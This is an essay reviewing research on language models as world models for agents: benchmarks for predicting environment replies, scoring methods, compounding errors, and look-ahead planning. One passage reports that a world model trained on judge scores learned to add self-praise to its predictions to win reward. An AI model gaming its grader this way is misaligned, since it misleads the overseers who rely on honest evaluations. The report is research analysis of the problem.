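Exact match, which requires the prediction to be identical to the real reply, tends to underestimate how well a model predicts the effects of actions. In one TextWorld episode, the agent examined a door, and the game replied "it is what it is, a wooden door". A fine-tuned model had predicted that the door "looks well-built". Exact match counts this prediction as wrong, although the remark has no effect on the rest of the game. Li and colleagues therefore treat TextWorld scores as a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

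The same measure can also overstate how well a model predicts. In WebShop, clicking on a size often returns the same page, so a model can predict that step correctly by copying the current page.

On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned model lacked some of the knowledge it needed to predict a service's replies, and a different scoring method would not fix that. A request for the codes of Japanese banks should return a list beginning with ABN AMRO Clearing Tokyo. The model returned a neatly formatted list that looked like the service's replies, but the banks were invented and had codes such as 12345678.

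### What an environment's own records add

The last row of the table comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a model far smaller than GPT-5. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4o play 40,000 episodes each of ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld and 70,000 of WebShop. They kept both successful and failed episodes and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to predict the environment's responses. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 recorded requests. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached almost the same scores.

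The amount of training data needed depends on the environment. Accuracy in the three text games levelled off at about 20,000 episodes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 7 billion. Accuracy in WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 episodes, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 requests. Larger models also improved accuracy more in these two environments.

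These high scores are weak evidence about pre-training, because a model can learn a simple enough environment without it. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026), a small network trained only on maze records predicted 98.1% of observations exactly. The table's results for prompted models are more relevant to what language models learn in pre-training. They show substantial but uneven prior knowledge, and a few examples help the models use much more of it.

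### Terminals, phones and search engines

Wording matters less when a judge compares the prediction with the real reply. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, introduced AgentWorldBench, which uses this approach. The benchmark has 2,170 predictions in seven digital domains: calls to external tools, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. Strong agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 first worked on tasks in the real environments. The model being tested must predict what the environment returned after a given action. Phone and computer screens appear as text descriptions.

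The judge, GPT-5.2, sees the real reply and gives the prediction one to five points on each of five dimensions:

- Format: whether the reply has the right structure, such as a proper shell prompt.
- Factuality: whether file contents, search results and other stated facts are correct.
- Consistency: whether the reply fits together and agrees with earlier steps.
- Realism: whether the environment would plausibly respond in this style, with these values.
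- Quality: whether the reply is complete without being too long.

The benchmark converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100. The judge requires an exact match only for content that the history determines, such as the result of a calculation, while a timestamp only has to be plausible.

Qwen-AgentWorld-397B scored highest, at 58.71, compared with 58.25 for GPT-5.4. These scores are not percentages of correct predictions. The Qwen Team had trained its model specifically as a world model on records from all seven domains, which raised its score from 54.74. A smaller version improved from 47.73 to 56.39. The gains from training are more convincing than the lead over GPT-5.4, which is weak evidence because it is less than half a point on a benchmark the Qwen Team developed itself.

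Web search was by far the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.82, compared with 70.10 for tool calls and 68.49 for software engineering. Factuality was the lowest of the five dimensions with all three judges. Both results make sense because a model can predict that a search will return a list of titles and snippets, but what they say depends on the current content of the web, which keeps changing.

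Three candidate judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. However, a judge is easier to game than an exact comparison. When the team trained the world model using judges' scores as a reward, it began to add self-praise to its predictions, such as remarks that an operation had completed successfully with every field filled in correctly. The team countered this by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks and specifying for the judge which parts had to match exactly.

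Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, published newer scores in October 2026 for four of the domains, using the same judge:

| Model | Terminal | Software engineering | Android | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 65.9 | 62.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60.7 | 63.5 | 57.3 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Trace2Env | 65.4 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 59.6 |

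GPT-5.6 Sol scored two to three points higher than GPT-5.4 in three domains and no higher in software engineering. Trace2Env, the researchers' own method, produced larger gains. It turns records of past sessions into a reference work on the environment, which the language model consults as it predicts, and it keeps a running record of the current state. The model's weights do not change. For the terminal, 20 recorded sessions were enough for a gain of almost ten points. Adding five similar recorded steps to the prompt gave part of this benefit. Much of what these models lack is information about the particular environment.

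### Training on terminal records alone

In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team started with a model that had general training but no training as a world model. They trained it with reinforcement learning on terminal records only, then tested it on the other text domains.

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
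| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The team concludes that the training strengthened general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. That may be part of it, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and a terminal log contains almost nothing about what a search engine will return. The model probably learned how to do the task instead, by working out the consequences of an action first and then answering in the form the judge rewards. If so, it already had much of the knowledge, and a little practice in an unrelated domain made that knowledge usable.

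Training on several environments together also helped in *From Word to World*. With 1,000 episodes from each environment, joint training improved accuracy most in TextWorld and WebShop, but accuracy in StableToolBench was higher when training used only that environment.

Training a model on a narrow set of tasks can make it worse at predicting results in others. *StateCraft* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to predict the next state in navigation tasks. Its accuracy on such tasks rose from 48% when prompted with a few examples to 86% after fine-tuning. But accuracy fell from 100% to zero on operations missing from its training, such as deleting all files that start with a certain letter, and from 83% to 18% on unfamiliar games. The model's small size may have made this worse, since a much larger model in the same comparison kept its ability to generalize.

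### Recognizing the right outcome

Recognizing the right next state is easier than writing it out, and for some purposes an agent only needs to recognize it. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three tests of recognition and related abilities on Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using simulated websites and desktop software.

In the first test, each model was given a page and an action and chose the next page from two candidates. The wrong candidate was the most similar page from the same session. The models chose correctly 77%, 81% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, they were given two short sequences of pages and had to pick the one from a successful attempt at the task. They scored between 84% and 87%.

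The remaining test required a complete plan for a task, which a judge compared with a tutorial for the software. Only 50%, 55% and 65% of the plans agreed with it. The researchers take this as evidence that language models fail over long horizons. But writing a plan requires choosing actions as well as predicting their results, and the judge checked for the right button names in the right places. When the models could look up tutorials, 85% to 95% of their plans passed. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the tutorials supplied the text that the judge was checking against, but it suggests that the models mainly lacked knowledge of the particular software. The samples were also small, at 100 page choices and 40 plans.

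How well a model recognizes the next state depends heavily on how the states are presented. In *MET-Bench* (2025), a model chooses the next state of a Minecraft game from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 88.4% of the time when the states were text, but only 41.8% when they were pictures from the player's viewpoint. Accuracy measured in text games may therefore not carry over to an agent that relies on a camera.

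### Working out the answer first

Most of the early tests used models that answered at once. Newer models can generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this makes a large difference when a prediction takes several steps to work out. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) measured it on computer programs. A running program changes its variables line by line, so predicting their values at a checkpoint is a test of world modeling in which the rules are fully known. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, with 400 tasks in each cell:

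| Task | High reasoning | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, short | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, long | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| State inside a checkpoint | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| State after a checkpoint | 63.5% | 12.6% |

The rules of the programming language are the same in both columns, but without reasoning the model rarely applied them correctly to a whole program state. An accurate prediction can need both knowledge of the rules, which may come from pre-training, and the ability to reason at length, which models learn mostly in later training.

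Results are similar in games with exact rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested next-state prediction in 35 such games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, correctly predicted every state in a version of Reversi, the game Othello is based on, and 95% of states in a version of Bomberman. Its accuracy in Bomberman fell to 80% when the roles were reversed. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model without such reasoning, got no Reversi state entirely right, although its predictions overlapped with the true states by 82% on average.

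LeCun's remark that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions is therefore too strong for text and software, but closer to the truth for pictures and for facts the model hasn't seen.

### How errors add up

An agent that plans several steps ahead, or trains on simulated experience, needs a whole rollout and not just one good prediction. If each step is correct with probability p, and success at one step is independent of success at the others, the probability that all n steps are correct is pⁿ. With GPT-4's best figure from the 31 games, ten steps give

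0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about one rollout in 170. With 99% accuracy per step, the result is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

so about one rollout in ten still contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation to argue that GPT-4 was not reliable enough to serve as a simulator.

The formula works well in a simple case. The maze network predicted 98.09% of single observations correctly, so by the formula it should get 85.7% of eight-step sequences completely right. It got 86.9% of them right.

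The formula works much less well for agents with tasks to complete. Li and colleagues let agents act inside their fine-tuned world models, recorded the actions, and replayed them in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the two success rates are equal. The table compares the formula with the average ratio over seven agents, using the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the world model.

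| Environment | Accuracy per step | All ten steps right, by the formula | Measured consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 98.7% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 86.8% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 3.1% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 9.5% | 0.67 |

The two right-hand columns measure different things. A rollout can contain many inexact predictions and still lead the agent to the right actions. Most of the errors in TextWorld are presumably like the remark about the wooden door. WebShop has a higher accuracy per step but a lower ratio, because its errors affect what the agent can buy.

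Errors also come in clusters. In WebShop, most came from search results, which the world model had to invent. When the researchers started each rollout with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

A single repeated error can also do much more damage than the formula suggests. Long and colleagues had an agent play ALFWorld inside a language model given only a prompt. The agent completed 97% of its tasks there, compared with 93% in the real game, but only 3% of its action sequences worked when replayed in the real game. In their example, the agent types a "put" command that the game does not accept. The language model replies that the object is now in place, and everything afterwards follows consistently from a state that the real game never reached. The prediction would have been right in a real kitchen, but it was wrong about which verbs the game's programmer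 had allowed. The same mistake can recur in every task that ends with putting an object somewhere.

With Trace2Env, which had notes from 40 recorded successes, 85% of the sequences worked. In ScienceWorld, the prompted model's ratio was already 0.53, and the same method raised it to 0.71.

In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned models did about as well in new surroundings as in the original test, with an average ratio of 0.94 for familiar rooms with a new layout and 0.96 for entirely new rooms or layouts. This is good evidence that the models had not just memorized floor plans. But the prompt fully described each new layout, including the drawers, so the models only had to apply familiar rules to it.

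The world models performed less well when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. Their training records all came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents take actions that it seldom took. In ScienceWorld, the ratio was 0.70 with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, compared with 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained one world model on 4,000 episodes from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. Training on the mixture raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 but lowered Claude's from 0.87 to 0.75. The taxi networks trained on efficient journeys had the same weakness.

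### Would the agent do the same thing?

A good score should distinguish errors that matter to an agent from any that don't, and several recent papers try to do this. The judge in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) checks whether a prediction captures what the action changed, and marks it wrong if it adds events that did not happen. *MemWM* (2026) scores whether a predicted state keeps the facts critical to behaviour.

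In *Beyond State Consistency* (April 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues proposed scoring a prediction by its effect on an agent's next action. To show why, they made two damaged versions of WebShop pages, one missing products that the agent did not need and the other missing the product it was about to click on.

| Score (higher is better) | Unneeded products missing | Needed product missing |
|---|---|---|
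| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Effect on the next action | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The page that made the task impossible scored higher on both word overlap and the GPT-4o judge's rating, because it was missing less text. The two pages had the same exact-match score. Only the last score in the table ranked them correctly.

To calculate it, the researchers take a recorded episode and a fixed language model that serves as a reference agent. They look up the next action a in the record and find the average log-probability per token, ℓ, that the reference agent gives to a, first after the real state and then after the predicted one. The score is

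R = −|ℓ(a | predicted state) − ℓ(a | real state)|.

The best possible value of R is 0, and the table rescales it to between 0 and 1. Suppose the action is a single token, and the reference agent gives it a probability of 0.8 on the real page but 0.08 on the predicted page. Then R is −2.3, or 0.1 after taking the exponential. The score also falls if the predicted page makes the action too likely, which matters because every agent appears to perform well in a simulator that leaves out obstacles.

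The researchers used this score as a reward to train the world models from *From Word to World* further. They measured the result with a stricter consistency ratio, the share of the tasks an agent solved in the real environment that it also solves on replay. The ordinary ratio can be high even when the agent solves different tasks on replay. With the original world model, the small agent Qwen3-8B had an ordinary ratio of 0.83 in WebShop but a strict ratio of only 0.35. The new training raised the strict ratio to 0.48, or from 10 to 14 of the 29 tasks the agent solved in the real environment. For GPT-4o the strict ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.84, and for GPT-5 it hardly changed. Exact-match accuracy, the usual measure, stayed at 79% in WebShop and so did not reflect the improvement.

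The clearest benefit of retraining the world model was that it produced fewer false successes. Qwen3-0.6B, a very weak agent, solved none of 200 TextWorld tasks in the real game, but it appeared to solve 85 of them in the original world model and 19 in the retrained one.

The results depend partly on the choice of reference agent. With a different reference agent, the strict ratio for GPT-5 in WebShop rose to 0.78, but Qwen3-8B's gain disappeared. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

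A more basic limitation is that the score covers only the recorded action. If the recorded agent went to the fridge next, a prediction that gets the contents of every kitchen drawer wrong can still receive full marks. Such errors hardly matter for an agent that repeats familiar tasks, but they do matter for one that explores and opens the drawers.

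## Does looking ahead with a language model lead to better decisions?

An agent can look ahead by predicting what each possible action would lead to, then taking the action with the best predicted result. Looking one step ahead is often not enough. Walking into the kitchen helps a robot put fruit in the fridge only if it then finds some fruit, picks it up and opens the fridge. But the number of plans multiplies with every step. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are 3.2 million five-step plans, far too many to simulate one by one with a language model.

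### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search simulates only a small share of the plans and concentrates on those that have gone well so far. It builds a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action that leads to another situation. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, divide each round of the search into four phases:

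- Selection: the program starts from the current situation and follows branches down the tree until it reaches a situation with no branches yet.
- Expansion: it adds branches there for some of the possible actions, and the world model predicts where each one leads.
- Simulation: it plays on from there to the end, with a simple rule to choose actions and the world model to predict their results.
- Back-propagation: it passes the rewards back up the path and updates the estimated value of every action along it.

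In the selection phase, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the estimated future reward of taking action a in situation s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s,a) is how many of those visits continued with a. The weight w sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose w is 1 and the search has passed through a hallway ten times. It went on to the kitchen eight times, with an average reward of 0.5, and to the dining room twice, with an average of 0.4. The kitchen scores 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04 and the dining room 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the next round tries the dining room, in case its first two rewards were unusually low. After a set number of rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, observes the actual result, and searches again.

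### Putting the fruit in the fridge

*Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Zhao, Lee and Hsu, 2023) introduced LLM-MCTS, which combines this kind of search with GPT-3.5. In the paper's example, someone asks a household robot to put fruit in the fridge. The house contains hundreds of objects, and the robot can see only the room it is in and the containers it has opened.

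The program first uses GPT-3.5 to estimate where objects are. To locate an apple, for example, it prompts GPT-3.5 several times and counts the answers. If six answers out of ten are the kitchen counter, three the dining table and one the bedroom, the program assigns those places probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program also uses GPT-3.5 to guide the search for actions. GPT-3.5 suggests next actions based on the task, what the robot sees and what it has done so far, and the program matches each suggestion to the most similar permitted action. The program gives every other action a small probability, so the search can also try actions GPT-3.5 never suggested.

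Each round of the search then draws one complete guess about the location of every object and tries out a plan in that imagined house. The selection rule includes the heuristic, π̂(a|h), which is the estimated probability that GPT-3.5 would suggest action a after the history h:

Q(h,a) + c π̂(a|h) √N(h) / (N(h,a) + 1).

At first this steers the search towards GPT-3.5's suggestions. If GPT-3.5 suggests starting in the bedroom, most simulated trips there find no apple, so the estimated value of going there falls and the search turns to other rooms. Real observations also correct the belief about where the apple is. If the robot looks at the counter and sees no apple, the counter's probability drops to zero, which leaves 75% for the dining table and 25% for the bedroom.

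The program already contains the effects of every action, so GPT-3.5 never has to predict what happens when the robot opens a fridge. It adds only knowledge of where people keep things to the world model. The experiment is therefore good evidence about that kind of common sense, but hardly any about whether GPT-3.5 can predict the effects of everyday actions.

The researchers tested the method on 800 tasks in VirtualHome, with a limit of 30 steps per task. These are the success rates in an apartment where the objects were in different places from those in the example data:

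| Task | Search alone | GPT-2, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, familiar request | 0% | 65.5% | 74.3% | 82.9% |
| Several objects, familiar requests | 0% | 39.9% | 43.3% | 71.9% |
| One object, new request | 0% | 33.4% | 67.8% | 79.3% |
| New combination of two requests | 0% | 12.8% | 54.0% | 70.4% |
| New combination of three requests | 0% | 1.1% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

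GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, learned from 10,000 expert runs. GPT-3.5 had only a few examples in its prompt, which the program picked from a pool of 200. Search helped GPT-3.5 most on the longest tasks, where a policy has the most chances to go wrong.

The search needed both GPT-3.5's guesses about where things were and its heuristic. Without the heuristic, the search never succeeded. With the heuristic but no information about where things were, it succeeded at most 3.2% of the time in any test, far less often than GPT-3.5 without any search, because it relied on values calculated in badly arranged imaginary houses. GPT-3.5's guesses were nearly good enough, since giving the program the true locations raised success in the new apartment by only two to six percentage points. Most of the remaining failures came from the heuristic, which would, for instance, make the program open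 and close the microwave repeatedly.

### When is a model better than a policy?

Zhao and colleagues also offer a general argument about when to ask a language model for knowledge of the world and when to ask it directly for actions. They suggest choosing whichever has the shorter description. The argument rests on a theorem from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule h that someone has learned from m independent examples satisfies

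error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

where |h| is the number of bits needed to write the rule down. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.07 for a rule of 1,000 bits and 0.71 for a rule of 100,000 bits. If both rules fit the examples equally well, the theorem promises much more about the short one.

A policy for multiplying two n-digit numbers, for example, amounts to a table with an answer for each pair, which has about 10²ⁿ entries, or 100 million for four-digit numbers. The alternative is a 100-entry table of single-digit products plus the method of long multiplication, and its length doesn't depend on n. Zhao and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 correctly multiplied every pair of single-digit numbers and 99% of two-digit pairs, but only 4% of four-digit pairs. A short program that looked up GPT-4's single-digit products and did the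 long multiplication itself would always get the right answer.

Air travel has the same structure. A list of direct flights grows roughly in proportion to the number of cities, while a table of the best next stop for every start and destination grows with the square of that number. For 1,000 cities with 20 direct flights each, the list has 20,000 entries and the table has about a million. The researchers had GPT-3.5 name the direct flights from a given city, and an ordinary search program assembled the route. This produced valid routes more often than asking GPT-3.5 for the whole route, and the advantage was larger for mid-size cities, which are more numerous. For a day of sightseeing, the researchers expect asking for the whole plan to work better, because an itinerary is much shorter than a list of every attraction in the city with its appeal and visiting time.

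The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, because their training examples are not independent and nobody knows how well a given model fits them in either role. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and use the theorem only as a guide. A bigger difficulty is that the argument assumes an efficient way to get from the model to a decision. In their household tasks, the description of where things are is much shorter than a list of routines for moving every object to every container, so the argument favours the model. Yet the model without the heuristic solved none of the tasks, because no one has an efficient procedure for working out from that description how to tidy a house.

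The two uses have also become less distinct since 2023. A model that reasons at length before answering can write out the long multiplication itself, so it can use its short table without a separate program.

### From blocks to web pages

RAP, which Hao and colleagues built at about the same time, did use the language model to predict the effects of actions. They tested LLaMA-33B, an early model from Meta, on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks into stacks. A program listed the legal moves, and LLaMA predicted how each would change the stacks. The search favoured moves that LLaMA rated as likely and that met more of the goal's conditions. Hao and colleagues report that RAP solved 64% of problems that took two, four or six steps, while the same model solved almost none when it simply wrote out its reasoning and a plan. In one setting, RAP's success rate was a third higher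 than that of GPT-4 without search. However, Blocksworld follows a few exact rules, unlike websites.

Web agents also can't always undo their mistakes. An agent can usually go back after following a link, but often can't after placing an order or changing a privacy setting. Earlier web agents searched for the right actions by trying them, but only on copies of websites that the researchers could reset after each mistake.

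Gu, Zhang and colleagues designed WebDreamer to avoid this (*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, 2024). At each page, a language model proposes several actions and drops the ones that look irrelevant. GPT-4o then briefly describes what each remaining action would change, and judges whether that would complete the task (1 point), keep it on track (0.5) or be wrong (0). WebDreamer averages the scores from several such judgements, takes the action with the highest average, and repeats the process on the real page that follows. In one example, the agent is looking for a disk in an online shop. It simulates clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box, then chooses "Electronics", which scores highest at 0.8.

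The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on one set of copied websites (VisualWebArena) and two sets of real ones:

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Search on real pages | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
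| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

GPT-4o had no special training as a world model, so the gains are evidence that a general language model can already predict web pages well enough to be useful. The gains are modest in absolute terms. On Mind2Web-Live, the agent completed five more of the 104 tasks. With look-ahead, it took two to three times as long as without, but only about a quarter as long as search on real pages.

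Some of the benefit might have come from giving GPT-4o a second chance to think about its options. To check, Gu and colleagues had it score the actions without predicting their results. This helped a little, but much less than the full method. WebDreamer worked best when it predicted one step ahead. It got worse with two or three steps, although it still beat the agent without look-ahead. The decline happened mainly because the language model proposed convenient next actions that weren't possible on the predicted page, such as clicking a button that wasn't there. Every imagined path then seemed to lead to success, so the agent had no basis for choosing between them.

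Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B trained further on 3.1 million web interactions. To collect them, a program clicked and typed on web pages more or less at random, and a larger model described what changed after each action. With this training, the small model helped the agent nearly as much as GPT-4o did. Training on another 25,000 examples from each VisualWebArena site raised the agent's score there from 21.9% to 23.2%.

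### Does prompting alone suffice?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, were less favourable about untrained models. They showed four models a page, an action and two possible next pages. On average, the models chose the right page 54.75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Mei and colleagues later ran a very similar test and got 81% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done hardly better than guessing in the earlier test. The result must depend heavily on details such as how the prompt presents the pages.

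Another of their tests measured how much perfect predictions would help. GPT-4o had to pick the right action out of ten, and did so 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% of the time when it also saw the real page that each action led to. Seeing one step ahead therefore helped, but GPT-4o still chose wrongly more than a quarter of the time, even with no prediction errors.

Chae and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a world model on 14,000 steps from WebArena, a set of copied websites. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so they trained it to describe only what changed. Its predictions raised an agent's success rate on WebArena's 812 tasks from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o, and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate rose from 11.6% to 22.3% on map tasks but hardly changed on shopping tasks, where the next page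 may list products that the world model has never seen.

They compared several versions on 200 of the tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Predictions available to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| From GPT-4o-mini, with two examples in the prompt | 17.5% |
| From the trained model, whole next page | 14.5% |
| From the trained model, changes only | 22.0% |

Here pre-trained knowledge did not help, and predicting whole pages hurt performance even after training. The differences are small, since a single task accounts for half a percentage point, but they fit WebDreamer's results with untrained Qwen models. In 2024, GPT-4o could predict web pages well enough to improve decisions, and weaker models mostly could not. GPT-4o-mini's failure is weak evidence of what the models of 2026 can do.

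In a sample of 50 faulty predictions from the trained model, 42% included things that would not be on the page, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how web pages work. For example, the model predicted good search results after the agent had typed a new search without deleting the old one. A further 24% were true but too vague to help the agent choose.

Describing only the changes also has a drawback. Li and colleagues note in their survey that, of the formats tested for WebDreamer, this one got worse fastest as the agent looked further ahead. A short description gives the model little information for predicting the next step.

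### Checking before paying

An agent doesn't have to simulate every click. In WebShop, an episode ends when the agent checks out, and a wrong purchase can't be undone. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had agents simulate only this step. If the world model predicted success, the agent went ahead and paid. Otherwise it went on shopping. The world model was one they had fine-tuned on WebShop, so the gains don't come from pre-training alone. The columns give the maximum number of checks in an episode:

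| Agent | None | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

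Every agent did better with checks than without, though a gain of one or two points could be chance. GPT-4-turbo gained most, probably because it had often bought the wrong thing too soon. More checks usually didn't help further. GPT-5 and Claude lost most of their gains when allowed 50 checks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did best with 50. The researchers' explanation is that each refusal becomes part of the episode's history, and after several refusals the agent starts to behave in ways that were rare in the world model's training data, which makes the world model's forecasts less reliable.

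Checking a purchase just before the agent pays is a much simpler task for a world model than simulating a whole shopping trip. The request and the chosen product are already known at that point, so the model only has to judge whether they match and doesn't have to generate search results.

### Judging a world model by its decisions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, argue that researchers should test world models on decisions. Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices. If two actions are really worth 80 and 100, an agent using estimates of 10 and 200 will pick the better one, even though both estimates are badly wrong. With estimates of 95 and 90, which are closer to the truth, it will pick the worse one. Accuracy also matters far more in some states than in others. For example, a walker on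 a cliff path needs to know exactly where the edge is, but only roughly where the fields inland are.

They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini three kinds of test in the 31 text games that Wang and colleagues had used, with the rules in the prompt:

- Verification: the model simulates the last part of a correct solution, or all of it, and predicts the final score and whether the game is over and won.
- Proposal: the model lists up to ten promising actions out of roughly 800, and the test checks whether the next action of a known solution is among them.
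- Planning: the model proposes an action, predicts its result, proposes the next, and so on. The researchers then run the finished plan in the real game.

GPT-4o usually included the right action in its list of ten. Both models got worse at verification as they had to simulate more of the solution, but the number of steps was a poor guide to difficulty. Some long tasks were easy, and others depended on one or two steps that the models nearly always got wrong, often because they required scientific knowledge. Averaging over all steps hides how much these few steps matter.

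The verification test included only correct plans, so a model that approved everything would look very good at recognizing success. Yang and colleagues point out this gap, which is serious because a shopping agent needs to notice when a plausible purchase is wrong. Plausible but faulty plans are hard to write, and the researchers left them for later work.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

In all the successful systems so far, a fixed program determines when to simulate. WebDreamer, for example, predicts the result of every serious candidate action, without letting the language model choose whether to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested agents that choose when to simulate.

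The researchers gave nine models that can process images the option of trying an action in a simulator before taking it for real. Four of the tasks required action: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were always right. They also used four sets of questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator.

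| Model | Action tasks with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse on the action tasks when they had the simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. On the picture questions, most models hardly ever used the simulator (GPT-4o in 0.2% of cases, GPT-5 never), and accuracy barely changed. Across the study, the agents misused about 15% of the forecasts. Some kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others used the simulator only to confirm their first idea instead of comparing several. When the researchers required agents to simulate before every real action, average results fell further.

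The forecasts on the action tasks were correct, so an imperfect world model can't explain the losses there. But Qian and colleagues may overstate the problem for agents that work with text. Their models received the forecasts as pictures, which language models tend to read less reliably than text. In the procedure they describe, each simulated step also uses up one of the agent's turns, so some agents may have run out of turns. Episodes with more simulations succeed less often, but this is weak evidence that simulating does harm, because an agent that is already stuck will probably simulate more.

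GPT-5's results also varied a lot between tasks. With the simulator, its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake task and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. One careless move can cause failure in either task, so one would expect foresight to help most in tasks like these. Developers can reduce the problem by having a program simulate several options and compare them, as WebDreamer does, or by training agents to decide when a simulation is worth running.

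### A simulator that looks things up

Invented facts were the most common error in Chae and colleagues' sample, and a model's general knowledge doesn't include what is in a particular customer's order. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulator that can look such things up. Before it predicts the result of an action, it can send up to six read-only queries to the real system, such as opening a file or searching a database. It can also run short Python programs for tasks such as replacing a word throughout a long document, because a language model might make mistakes when retyping the text.

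Reading one item at a time helps because each item can show where to look next. A customer record may lead to an account, the account to a refund policy, and the policy to an exception that determines the outcome. If there are three steps with ten possible next items at each, a simulator that follows the trail needs at most four reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance faces 1,000 possible trails and, by the researchers' theorem, may need to read hundreds of items to be reliable.

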